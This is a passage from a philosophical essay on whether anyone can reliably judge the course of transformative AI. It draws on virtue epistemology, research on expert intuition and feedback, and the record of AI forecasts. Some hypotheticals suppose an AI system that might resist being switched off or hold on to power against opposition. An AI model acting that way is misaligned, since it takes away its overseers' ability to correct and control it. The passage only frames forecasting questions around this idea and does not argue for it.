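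A competent judge of AI risk could be like this man. If nobody can identify her as competent, she may still have the ability and may know what she claims to know, but her listeners are worse off. Of the 100 forecasters in the earlier example, 20 are right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and the other 80 toss coins. A listener who picks one at random will hear the right answer 56 percent of the time. If the listener happens to pick a competent forecaster and hears the truth, she is like the driver who happens to look at the real barn, and on Greco's view she does not know.

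She would do better to ask all 100 and go with the majority. If the forecasters make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 89 percent of the time, even though nobody can tell which of them are competent. But if the 80 all copy the same coin toss, the majority will be right only half the time. People who make forecasts about AI read one another's work and look at the same results, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It is hard to know how much this lowers the majority's accuracy without outcomes to compare its answers with.

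Meanwhile, people will keep flagging others as good informants by visible signs such as fame, fluency or a job at a leading laboratory. These signs may go with good judgment about the long-term effects of AI, but a listener who relies on them assumes a connection that she would need to check.

### Can knowledge come from an unreliable ability?

All of this assumes that knowledge requires a reliable ability. If it does not, more people might know something about the future of AI. Turri points out that people often give credit for successes that come from unreliable abilities. Ted Williams, in Turri's opinion the best hitter in baseball history, got a hit only about four times in ten in his best season. An eleven-month-old who takes his first two steps has achieved something, even though he usually falls.

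In later work Turri concludes that knowledge does not require reliability either. On his view, which he calls abilism, a true belief is knowledge if it manifests the believer's ability, even if that ability fails more often than it succeeds. He also argues from how scientists infer the best explanation of their data. Suppose one hypothesis has a 49 percent chance of being true and 51 rivals have a 1 percent chance each. The leading hypothesis is far better than any rival, and Turri thinks that if it does explain the data, a scientist who accepts it can know that it does.

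Meeker (2022), in *Abilism Ascendant?*, answers with the example of Amanda, who is the best in a large contest at finding Waldo, a cartoon figure hidden in crowded pictures. Given ten seconds per picture, she finds him 40 percent of the time, while most of her rivals manage 10 to 20 percent. But she does not mistake other figures for Waldo, and when she fails to find him, she forms no belief about where he is, so nearly all her beliefs about his location are true. Her ability is reliable in the sense that matters for knowledge, although she often fails at the task. Similarly, Meeker says that Williams could hit a ball very reliably and that his average was low because he faced some of the best pitchers in the world.

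This is a good reply to the sporting examples, but the scientist, unlike Amanda, forms a belief, and that belief is more likely to be false than true. Meeker doubts that inferences this unreliable give knowledge. That seems right, since the scientist would be wise to bet against her own hypothesis at even odds.

If Turri were right, some forecasters who fail Greco's test would still count as having knowledge about AI. A forecaster who picks the right one of four scenarios 30 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent, has a slight ability. On Turri's view, she could know which scenario was coming whenever her success manifested that ability. But nobody should act on her word alone, so calling her a knower would not serve Craig's purpose.

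It would also be very hard to find out that she had the ability. Suppose an observer accepts a 5 percent risk of mistaking a guesser for a competent forecaster and wants an 80 percent chance of recognising a competent one. He would need nearly 500 yes-or-no questions with known answers to detect her slight ability, compared with fewer than 20 for someone who is right 80 percent of the time.

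## Whether there can be a competence for an event without precedent

A person can have an ability before anyone tests it, even if detecting it would take 500 questions. So the difficulty of testing someone's judgment about transformative AI does not show that she lacks competence. But such competence may still be impossible if it makes no sense to call a person reliable about something that has never happened.

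### Fragile glasses that never break

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) holds that someone can have an ability they never use, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. She thinks people have an ability if they would succeed in a large enough share of possible situations.

Someone can also have an ability without an opportunity to use it. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, separates whether an ability requires an opportunity from how wide a range of circumstances the ability covers. An organist who can play only one particular organ still has that narrow ability when she is locked out of the church where it stands. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, similarly finds it strange to say that a glass wrapped in styrofoam has lost its power to break.

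Unlike the glass, a judge of transformative AI is already using whatever disposition she has, because she is forming beliefs about the subject now. Those beliefs have yet to succeed or fail. She is like an archer with an arrow in the air, whose skill does not depend on where that one arrow lands.

So the lack of a precedent does not rule out a competence. But people have positive evidence that an unbroken glass is fragile. They have seen many similar glasses break. They also know that stress gathers at the tip of a crack and that glass, because of its structure, cannot relieve the stress by bending as copper can.

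The first reason mostly doesn't apply to a judge of transformative AI, because nobody like her has judged such an event and then seen it happen. The record of people who foresaw earlier technologies may not support her competence either. Wine glasses share what makes them break, but nobody has shown that success in forecasting AI depends on the same things as success in forecasting electricity.

Structure is more promising. The first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, is an example. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, and some of the scientists had worried that one might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists on the project worked out that it would not. They lacked some of the numbers they wanted, but they knew enough about colliding nuclei and hot gas to see that such a fire would lose energy faster than it gained it, even on pessimistic assumptions. Because the explosion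 was governed by familiar physics, it seems right to say that these physicists were already competent, before the test, to judge an event without precedent.

The scientists were much less competent to judge the size of the explosion. Bets in their pool ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, though some were probably not serious. Isidor Rabi arrived last and won with 18,000 tons, which he took because it was the only number left, so his bet was accurate but not apt.

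A judge of transformative AI also has some familiar parts to work with, such as the price of computing power, the speed at which companies adopt new tools, and the ways software fails under attack. But she lacks a tested theory of what a system will do if it outperforms people at most work and has real power. If the outcome depends mainly on the familiar parts, someone who understands them well could be a reliable judge of it. But if Yudkowsky is right that many of the fatal problems will appear only in more capable systems, understanding the familiar parts will not be enough. So whether anyone can have this competence depends partly on a fact about AI, namely how much people can learn about powerful systems by studying weaker ones.

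Philosophers disagree about whether a competence can depend on the outside world in this way. Gómez Alonso discusses Jennifer McKitrick's example of a key, which loses its power to open a particular lock if somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. On McKitrick's view, a judge of transformative AI is like a key cut before the lock existed, and she may not have the competence until it is settled what the AI will be like. Gómez Alonso rejects this view and holds that a competence depends only on the person. The disagreement makes little difference to anyone who wants a reliable forecast, because nobody can tell by examining the judge alone whether her habits of thought will fit the AI that people build.

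A competence also has to cover more than one case. Gómez Alonso points out that two people might be equally disposed to lose their tempers in a given situation although only one is irascible, because irascibility depends on how someone reacts across many situations. Someone who would predict disaster regardless of the evidence is in the same position as Frank, who always forecast fast progress. A competent judge has to be reliable across the different ways the event could go.

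### One forecast with several success rates

That still leaves open what kind of forecast she has to be reliable at. Conee and Feldman (1998) point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that the sequence of events that produces a belief happens only once. Reliability is a tendency, so we can call the sequence reliable only if we treat it as an instance of some type. The generality problem arises because the sequence belongs to endlessly many types. Conee and Feldman were attacking process reliabilism, but virtue reliabilists have the same difficulty, because a competence is always a competence at some type of task.

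In an invented case, a company plans to let an AI system run a regional power grid. Ines, an analyst, predicts that a year after the handover the company's staff will still be able to take back control whenever they want. She has noticed that the system obeyed every order to stop during testing, and she believes that companies usually keep manual controls in working order and that the system will have no reason to resist. Suppose we knew how often she would be right about each type of question in conditions that could easily arise.

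| What Ines is doing | How often she would be right |
|---|---|
| Forecasting from a system's test results | 90% |
| Forecasting how organisations will handle a new technology | 70% |
| Forecasting what a new kind of agent will do with real power | 50% |

All three descriptions fit her forecast. If competence requires being right 75 percent of the time, she made the forecast competently under the first description but not under the other two, and under the last she does no better than chance.

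Conee and Feldman say that a solution has to be principled. Someone who announces that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then decides which type is suitable by looking at the winners, has told us nothing about horses. In the same way, people who already trust Ines will describe her as reading test results, and people who distrust her will say she is guessing about a new kind of agent. The solution also has to give believable verdicts, and it must not covertly rely on some other standard. A philosopher who recognised only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, would be judging beliefs by their evidence while claiming to be a reliabilist.

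If we combine the descriptions and count only forecasts that fit all of them, very few remain, and if we keep adding details, this forecast will soon be the only one left. Conee and Feldman give an example of what goes wrong with the narrowest types. Jones counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm, because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly that pattern of notches, then his method, described narrowly enough, never fails. The problem is even worse for a one-off event, because a type that contains only a single forecast must have an actual success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so every lucky guess about the event would count as perfectly reliable.

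Broad types have the opposite fault. For the sake of argument, Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's proposal that a type is reliable if it would yield mostly truths across a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter". Nobody typically encounters transformative AI, so a forecaster could pass this test and still be unreliable in that situation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) makes the related point, in defence of ordinary knowledge, that the abilities behind our achievements need not be reliable in unusual environments. That allowance is sensible for eyesight or batting, but it means that Ines may have a real competence that stops being reliable just when AI becomes transformative.

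Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless. Michael Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification has some version of the problem, which would make it a poor reason to prefer a rival. But even if he is right, anyone deciding whether to rely on Ines still needs to know which row of the table to use.

### Letting the decision choose the type

Virtue reliabilists can say that the relevant types are the ones that make up intellectual virtues, but as Fairweather and Montemayor point out in *Epistemic Dexterity*, they must then say which dispositions those are. Sosa once suggested that the relevant types are those about which a community can usefully generalise. Conee and Feldman answer that several types may be useful at once, as all three of Ines's types are.

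Greco's answer is more definite. As Turri explains in *Review of Achieving Knowledge*, Greco follows Craig in thinking that people use the concept of knowledge to flag good sources for practical reasoning. So when somebody says that Ines knows something, the decision under discussion determines which environment, conditions and success rate are relevant.

Suppose an engineer is choosing between two systems that have been through the same tests, and wants to know whether Ines reads test results well. The first row of the table applies, and the engineer can call her competent. A minister deciding whether any AI should run the grid is more concerned with what such a system will do once it has power. The last row applies to that decision, and by that standard Ines is not competent. The two verdicts are compatible, just as someone can be a good baseball player by neighbourhood standards and a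 bad one by major-league standards.

This partly meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle, since the engineer and the minister can each identify their decision before they have a view on whether Ines is right. But Fairweather and Montemayor object that practical interests vary, and ask which we should pick. In Greco's example, a gambler claims to know which horse will win. His wife is worried about money and doubts that he knows, while his friends want tips and are eager to say he does. Fairweather and Montemayor suspect that these verdicts reflect hesitance and eagerness more than any facts about the gambler. They contrast this with a car accident that the police blame on speed and city planners blame on the design of the road. In that case, both groups at least point to something that helped cause the crash.

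A company that hopes to sell the grid system is in much the same position as the gambler's friends. Greco could reply that the company's interests determine only which success rate is relevant, not what that rate is. If Ines is right half the time about new kinds of agent, the company's eagerness to sell doesn't change that.

His answer has more trouble where no practice exists. When the man on the African plain asks his friend in the tree about predators, both already know what animals live there and what might hide one. The minister wants good forecasts about new kinds of agent, but that description is vague. If she counts Ines's forecasts about today's AI agents, which people can switch off, Ines might be right 80 percent of the time. If she counts only forecasts about systems that could hold on to power against opposition, the figure might be 30 percent. To choose between these groups,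 she would have to know which similarities between AI systems affect whether people can take back control. She cannot learn that by thinking harder about what she wants, and it is much of what she hoped to learn from a competent forecaster.

Someone could still have a competence here. Some similarities between AI systems presumably affect whether people can control them, even though nobody has identified those similarities. If so, there can be a fact about how often Ines would be right across the systems that share them. In an established field, researchers have usually identified such similarities already, so a decision-maker can rely on the field's categories without thinking about them, but the minister has no such categories to use.

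### What a judge may take for granted

A forecaster also relies on many things that she could not have checked. Sosa (2019), in *Reflection and Security*, introduced default assumptions to explain how a performance can still deserve credit. In *Skepticism and Default Assumptions* (2021), he defines a default assumption as one that people in a given domain can make without negligence or recklessness.

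Sosa's main example is a baseball fielder at a night game. She needs the floodlights to stay on but does not know that they will, and the wiring may be close to failing. If the lights stay on and she makes a skilful catch, she gets full credit. According to Pritchard's *Sosa on scepticism and the background* (2024), Sosa even thinks she would be negligent if she let worries about the lights distract her from the ball. So a background condition has to hold, but she need not know that it does, and it may hold only by luck. Sosa recognises background conditions for each of his three parts of a complete competence.

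Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* compares Sosa's position with a well-known argument about moral responsibility. Abe thinks it over and decides to raise his arm. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist would have made him decide to raise it if he had shown any sign of not doing so. Abe could not have done otherwise, but most philosophers who discuss the case hold him responsible, because the neuroscientist never intervened. Likewise, the floodlights could have failed, but that possibility played no part in how the fielder made her catch.

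This removes one objection to the possibility of competence about transformative AI. A forecaster may be unable to rule out a war that stops the production of computer chips, or a sudden end to the trends she relies on. On Sosa's account she does not need to rule these out, as long as they do not happen.

Sosa goes further with the case of Simone, which Greco describes in his review of *Epistemic Explanations*. Simone is an ace fighter pilot whose superiors routinely test her in a flight simulator without telling her. She cannot tell the simulator from a real aircraft, so she always believes that she is flying a real mission. Today she is flying a real one. Sosa holds that all her competences are in place and that her judgments about the flight are knowledge. But she is lucky that they are in place, because she could easily have been in the simulator. She therefore lacks what Sosa calls secure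 knowledge, a further grade that requires the competences behind it to be safely in place.

Sosa treats a larger case in the same way. Suppose aliens toss a coin to decide whether to put all of humanity into a simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, and it lands in our favour. He thinks people would still know what they knew before, though not securely.

A forecaster of transformative AI could be like Simone, who cannot tell whether she is in the aircraft or the simulator. AI development might easily have taken a course on which the forecaster's methods failed, and she might not have noticed. If it did not take that course, Sosa can still say that she is competent and that she knows. But this will not help people decide whether to listen to her, because they cannot tell which course AI development has taken either. They need a forecaster whose methods would also have worked if things had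 gone a little differently, which is roughly what Greco requires of any ability.

Greco objects that Sosa's treatment of default assumptions conflates two claims. The first, which virtue epistemologists have always accepted, is that people can know things without knowing that the background conditions hold. The second is that people must actually make the default assumptions in order to know. Greco argues that the second claim explains nothing that the first does not. Sosa needs only the first to point out that a sceptic who says we know nothing because we might be dreaming makes the same mistake as someone who belittles a superb catch because the lights might have failed. The second claim is not needed to explain secure knowledge either, since secure knowledge depends on whether the background conditions hold safely and not on what anyone assumes about them.

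Greco leaves open whether the requirement has other benefits. His criticism makes it easier to count as competent about transformative AI. If competence required a stock of proper assumptions, nobody could be competent in a new field that lacked one, whereas the modest claim requires only that the conditions hold.

A baseball fielder can ignore the lights at a night game without being negligent, because someone else looks after them, long experience shows that they seldom go out, and the umpires will stop play if they do. Forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable division of labor, track record or safeguard to rely on.

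Pritchard adds that, for Sosa, people can rely on an assumption only if they are not ignoring a specific reason to doubt it. Forecasters of transformative AI have specific reasons to doubt many of the assumptions they would most like to make. They might assume, for example, that the methods used to control today's systems will work on stronger ones, which Yudkowsky denies, or that a machine can match human intelligence without copying the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. These critics may be wrong, but a forecaster who has heard their arguments and carries on as before is ignoring a specific reason for doubt, and so, on Sosa's view, cannot rely on the assumption.

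Someone forecasting transformative AI can keep the ordinary defaults of research, such as that her memory works and that the test results she reads are genuine. These defaults are sometimes false. Bill, the forecaster who trusted a report about a program that had been fed the answers, made no careless assumption, but his situation was bad anyway. She cannot assume by default that future AI will resemble present AI in any particular respect. A weather forecaster can rely on physics for the assumption that air will behave tomorrow as it does today, but she has to argue for the corresponding claim about AI, so her competence has to cover that claim too.

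It may also be harder to say when she is in suitable conditions. On Comesaña's reading, Sosa seems willing to grant that nobody can specify the normal conditions for a competence without relying on the idea of knowledge, because they are the conditions in which the competence would produce knowledge. People agree on countless examples of someone knowing a thing's colour, but on none of someone knowing how transformative AI will turn out.

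### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A judge might meet all these conditions and still fail because the truth never occurred to her. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford developed this worry about scientific theories in his 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals. That works only if the true theory is among the candidates, and Stanford argues from the history of science that it often has not been. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, although their evidence equally supported one that nobody had yet thought of.

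One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies produce the material of inheritance. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to conceive that the parent's body and the child's might both grow from material passed down the generations. Darwin was very good at judging evidence, but that skill could not help him choose a theory he had not thought of.

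Forecasters often work by elimination too. Suppose a judge lists the main courses that AI development could take and picks the most likely one. When her list includes the actual course, she picks it 80 percent of the time. If her lists include it only half the time, she will be right 40 percent of the time. To be right 75 percent of the time, her lists would have to include it about 94 percent of the time. Nobody knows how complete such lists are for transformative AI. Bill's list in 2022 did not include the kind of system that won the gold medal three years later.

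One reply is that some claims can be true whichever course events take. In Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a spectator who cannot predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves can still predict that he will beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, someone might claim to know that a contest between humanity and a much more intelligent machine would end badly, without knowing how it would go.

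Claims of this kind are less exposed to Stanford's problem, and a person could in principle be competent at making them. But the chess spectator can draw on many games in which the better player won, and the rules limit what either player can do. Nobody has a list of the possible moves in the development of AI. The unconceived possibilities also include ways for things to go well, such as a method of control that no one has invented or an obstacle that prevents the contest from starting. So a judge can set them aside only if she has reason to think they lead to the same result as the possibilities she knows about.

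A more modest reply is to leave room for them. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 80 percent to the courses on her list, and estimates that disaster would follow in one tenth of those cases. She gives the remaining 20 percent to courses that nobody has thought of. Since she knows nothing about them, she cannot say whether disaster would follow in none of those cases or in all of them. The total probability of disaster is then

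0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × r

where r is the unknown share of unconceived courses that end in disaster. The result can be anything from 8 to 28 percent.

The 20 percent is also a judgment, and she could be bad at making it. She might base it on how often earlier technology forecasters failed to list what actually happened, though she would then have to decide which earlier forecasts resemble hers. But if she can make such estimates reliably, she could be competent to say that the risk lies in that range, even if nobody could be competent to say that it is 12 percent.

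## How feedback trains judgment, and what can replace it

If anyone can make reliable estimates about transformative AI, she must have got that skill from somewhere. People usually become good judges by making many judgments, finding out which were right, and adjusting. That suggests a simple argument against competence:

1. People acquire skill at judgment by learning from feedback.
2. Nobody has had feedback on judgments about transformative AI.
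3. So probably nobody is skilled at making them.

Geraldine, the basketball player, learned to shoot while she could see the hoop, so she might keep her skill for a while behind a curtain. This argument is about players who have always shot from behind the curtain. If it is sound, there are probably no good judges of transformative AI to identify.

### Where good intuition comes from

The best-known support for the first premise comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree about it. Gary Klein admired experts' intuitions. He had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no flaw. Daniel Kahneman was more sceptical. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell who would do well. He continued to feel that he had this insight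 even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they agreed about most things, and they treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the current situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier situations, often without her noticing the cue. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what happens next, and if the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

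Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

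Stock traders get feedback every day, but their work fails the first condition. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, other people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Traders therefore have almost no reliable patterns to learn, and can practise for decades without getting better at picking winners.

Feedback can even create a false sense of skill. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who kept sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. In other cases, feedback arrives for only some decisions. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that managers see how the people they hired turn out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. Someone who persuades a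 company not to release an AI system may likewise never find out whether it was dangerous.

Kahneman and Klein think that if someone has had no chance to learn, her intuitions could be sound only by luck.

When experts fail, it can be hard to tell which condition is missing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But the experts would also have failed if politics had regularities that slow and ambiguous feedback kept them from learning. This difference matters for transformative AI because people might discover regularities in its course without feedback,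 but no method will help if its course depends on accidents.

### Tasks that produce experts

A judge's performance depends heavily on the task. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of temperature and precipitation forecasters, found much larger differences between tasks than between forecasters.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already used this idea to explain why psychologists disagreed about experts. Those who found experts impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Those who found them disappointing had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts.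 He linked good and poor performance to these features of the task:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
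| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Shanteau listed professions in which experts judge well and professions in which they judge poorly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed in this way. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. In the same way, someone could be an expert on today's AI systems and have no skill at judging what later ones will do.

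### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied the list to predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. The only feature they found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect some errors. Otherwise the task looked very hard to become good at, above all because most forecasters would never get any feedback.

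Armstrong and Sotala then examined a database of predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that the 62 predictions from experts looked almost identical to the 33 from non-experts. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and a slightly larger share of the non-expert ones (13 of 33) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything.

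Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that the comparison rested on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in the public spreadsheet that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, where 62 entries read "expert authority". That label covered both experts who gave a hunch without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. No column recorded who was an expert. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

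Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, and Grace published the result:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although the data are sparse. This removes a reason to think that researchers know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they understand it better, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to enter the field.

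The disagreement among forecasters remains after the correction. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and when two predictions are that far apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. Many of these forecasters must therefore have been poor judges of the date, though a few could have been good.

The finding that failed predictions resemble later ones also still holds, since it does not depend on who was an expert. It is weak evidence, because there were only 15 failures and because anyone who keeps saying "twenty years" may eventually be right. A prediction made in 2012 that looked 16 to 25 years ahead pointed to 2028 to 2037. If human-level AI arrives in those years, some people who chose the date out of habit will have been accurate without being apt.

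The theoretical case against the forecasters still holds because Shanteau's list never depended on the spreadsheet, but the evidence for that case now comes mainly from other fields.

### Borrowing other people's feedback

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Many judgments about transformative AI come instead from long explicit arguments, such as the one in Landgrebe and Smith's book. If explicit reasoning can partly replace feedback, the first premise of the causal argument is too strong.

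Simple formulas often do better than experienced people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Rules do well largely because they are consistent, while a person may judge the same case differently on different days. But building such a rule requires a good list of variables, a measurable outcome, conditions stable enough to keep the rule from going out of date, and many similar past cases, and nobody has a collection of past cases of transformative AI.

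One kind of formula can be built without knowing any outcomes. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He used each clinician's answers to build a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new patients, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

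A forecaster of transformative AI could try Goldberg's method by writing down how much weight she gives each kind of evidence and sticking to those weights. This would make her judgments more consistent, but they would be consistently wrong unless she already gives weight to roughly the right things.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts, which lets forecasters get feedback on some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will become transformative once developers use enough computing power, that the amount they use grows tenfold every two years, and that they need between a hundred and ten billion times as much as they use now. Transformative AI is then between 4 and 20 years away. Forecasters get regular feedback on the growth rate and might know it to within 10 percent, an error that would move the later date by only about two years. Nearly all the uncertainty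 comes from how much computing power is needed, and they get no feedback on that until transformative AI arrives.

The forecaster also assumes that computing power is enough. Armstrong and Sotala contrast "grind", progress from steady work and money, with progress that needs a new insight. People are often good at predicting grind, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. One of their examples is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when they wrote. Anyone who extends a trend in computing power to a date for transformative AI has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

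Theory can do more, because it draws on feedback that other people received. As Larrick and Feiler explain, medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, and people know which mushrooms are poisonous because somebody else once ate them. The physicists who ruled out the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere also relied on many earlier experiments. So a person can become competent with very little feedback of her own.

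She still needs a theory that somebody has tested in conditions enough like hers. Larrick and Feiler describe the Gaussian copula, a formula the financial industry used to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were linked. It was elegant and popular, but it didn't account for how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell. Wide acceptance can't replace a test either, since doctors bled their patients for centuries because they believed it helped.

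Simulators can also supply practice that real life does not. Pilots use them to rehearse situations too dangerous to create in the air, and what they learn is useful because engineers know how real aircraft behave. Someone who built a simulator for losing control of a powerful AI system would have to base it on her own beliefs about how the system would act, so people who trained on it would become good at predicting those beliefs.

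People who forecast today's AI systems get real feedback, but Larrick and Feiler report that expertise in one field seldom carries over to another. A chess player who can escape checkmate is no better than anyone else at detecting fraud. Forecasting today's AI is more like judging transformative AI than chess is like detecting fraud, but the two may still require different skills.

These substitutes weaken the causal argument most for the familiar parts of the problem, such as the cost of computing. They help much less with the behaviour of systems more capable than people, unless someone finds a theory that can be tested on weaker systems and still holds for stronger ones.

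### A competence with no history

The causal argument concerns how people normally acquire competence. Whether a competence needs a history at all is a separate question. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys him and, by pure chance, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks off and talks just as Davidson would have.

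Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* recounts how Sosa used the Swampman case in 1993 against proper functionalism, the view that knowledge requires faculties that work as they were designed to, whether by God or evolution. Sosa thought Swampman could know things soon after he appeared, if not at once, although nobody designed him and he had no ancestors.

This fits Sosa's view that competence depends on how a person would do if she tried, not on how she came to be that way. Buhr and colleagues consider a Swampman who starts with no beliefs but has ordinary human senses. On Sosa's account, he gains animal knowledge as soon as he looks around. Sosa calls a success "fully apt" when it is apt and also guided by a competent assessment that one would succeed aptly. Swampman cannot yet achieve this, because he would need memories of how he had done before to assess his own skill.

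Real infants have competences they did not learn. Boyce and Moon cite experiments in which four-month-olds correctly anticipated when a moving object would reappear from behind a screen. But such abilities evolved over a long time, presumably because ancestors with worse instincts left fewer descendants. Evolution could not have fitted anyone's instincts to transformative AI, so an untrained person who was good at judging it would be more like Swampman than like an infant.

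Defenders of proper functionalism have several replies, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* surveys. Alvin Plantinga, the view's leading defender, doubts that Swampman is possible. He and Kenneth Boyce also suggest that Swampman's beliefs are true only by luck, as in Gettier cases.

Boyce and Moon add the case of Billy, a human infant with a birth defect that makes him believe a red ball has ceased to exist whenever it goes behind a screen. Zork, an alien infant, forms the same belief, but this is normal for his species, because certain red balls on his planet do vanish when an observer looks away. If Billy goes to Zork's planet, the two infants will form the same true belief by the same physical process. Boyce and Moon think that only Zork's belief is knowledge. Sosa must either agree and explain the difference, which seems to come down to design or species,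 or disagree and credit Billy for a true belief that a birth defect produced.

Sosa could accept the second option. Billy's defect would make him reliable about these red balls as long as he stayed on the planet, and Greco's view that abilities are relative to an environment supports the same conclusion. Still, it sounds odd to say that Billy knows, so the objection has some force.

Suppose a thousand people each weigh the evidence about transformative AI differently, and none has had any feedback. One of them, Vera, happens to weigh it in a way that would make her reliable however AI developed. On Sosa's account she is competent, while Boyce and Moon could say that she is right by accident, like Billy. If Sosa is correct, a lack of feedback makes competence unlikely but not impossible.

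Her listeners gain little from this. Feedback makes good judges more common by correcting bad ones, and nothing has corrected the other 999. A listener who picks one of the thousand at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking Vera. Vera cannot tell that she is the good judge either, because, as Kahneman and Klein observe, sound intuitions feel no different from unsound ones.

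## What a track record of probabilities can show

Listeners could still look for Vera by comparing what each of the thousand people predicted with what happened. This is simple when people answer yes or no, as the four forecasters did about the Olympiad gold medal. But most judgments about AI risk are probabilities. If someone puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent, she hasn't said whether it will happen, so neither outcome makes her right or wrong.

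Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim her credence. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, remarks that it would be odd to call a credence of 0.5 that the streets are wet true or false. Since virtue reliabilists explain credit in terms of true belief, they need another kind of success for credences. The usual choice is accuracy, which is how close the credence is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false.

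### Calibration and two scoring rules

In an invented example, three forecasters estimate the probability that AI systems will pass each of ten tests this year. Paula says 80 percent for five of the tests and 20 percent for the other five. The systems pass four tests in the first group and one in the second. Rosa divides the tests in the same way but says 95 percent and 5 percent. Quentin says 50 percent for every test.

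Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Paula and Quentin are both perfectly calibrated. Rosa is not, because she gave some results a 95 percent probability and only 80 percent of them came about.

A scoring rule gives each forecast its own penalty. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When Paula says 80 percent, her penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the systems pass and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if they fail. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her penalty is then 0.22 if the systems pass and 1.61 if they fail.

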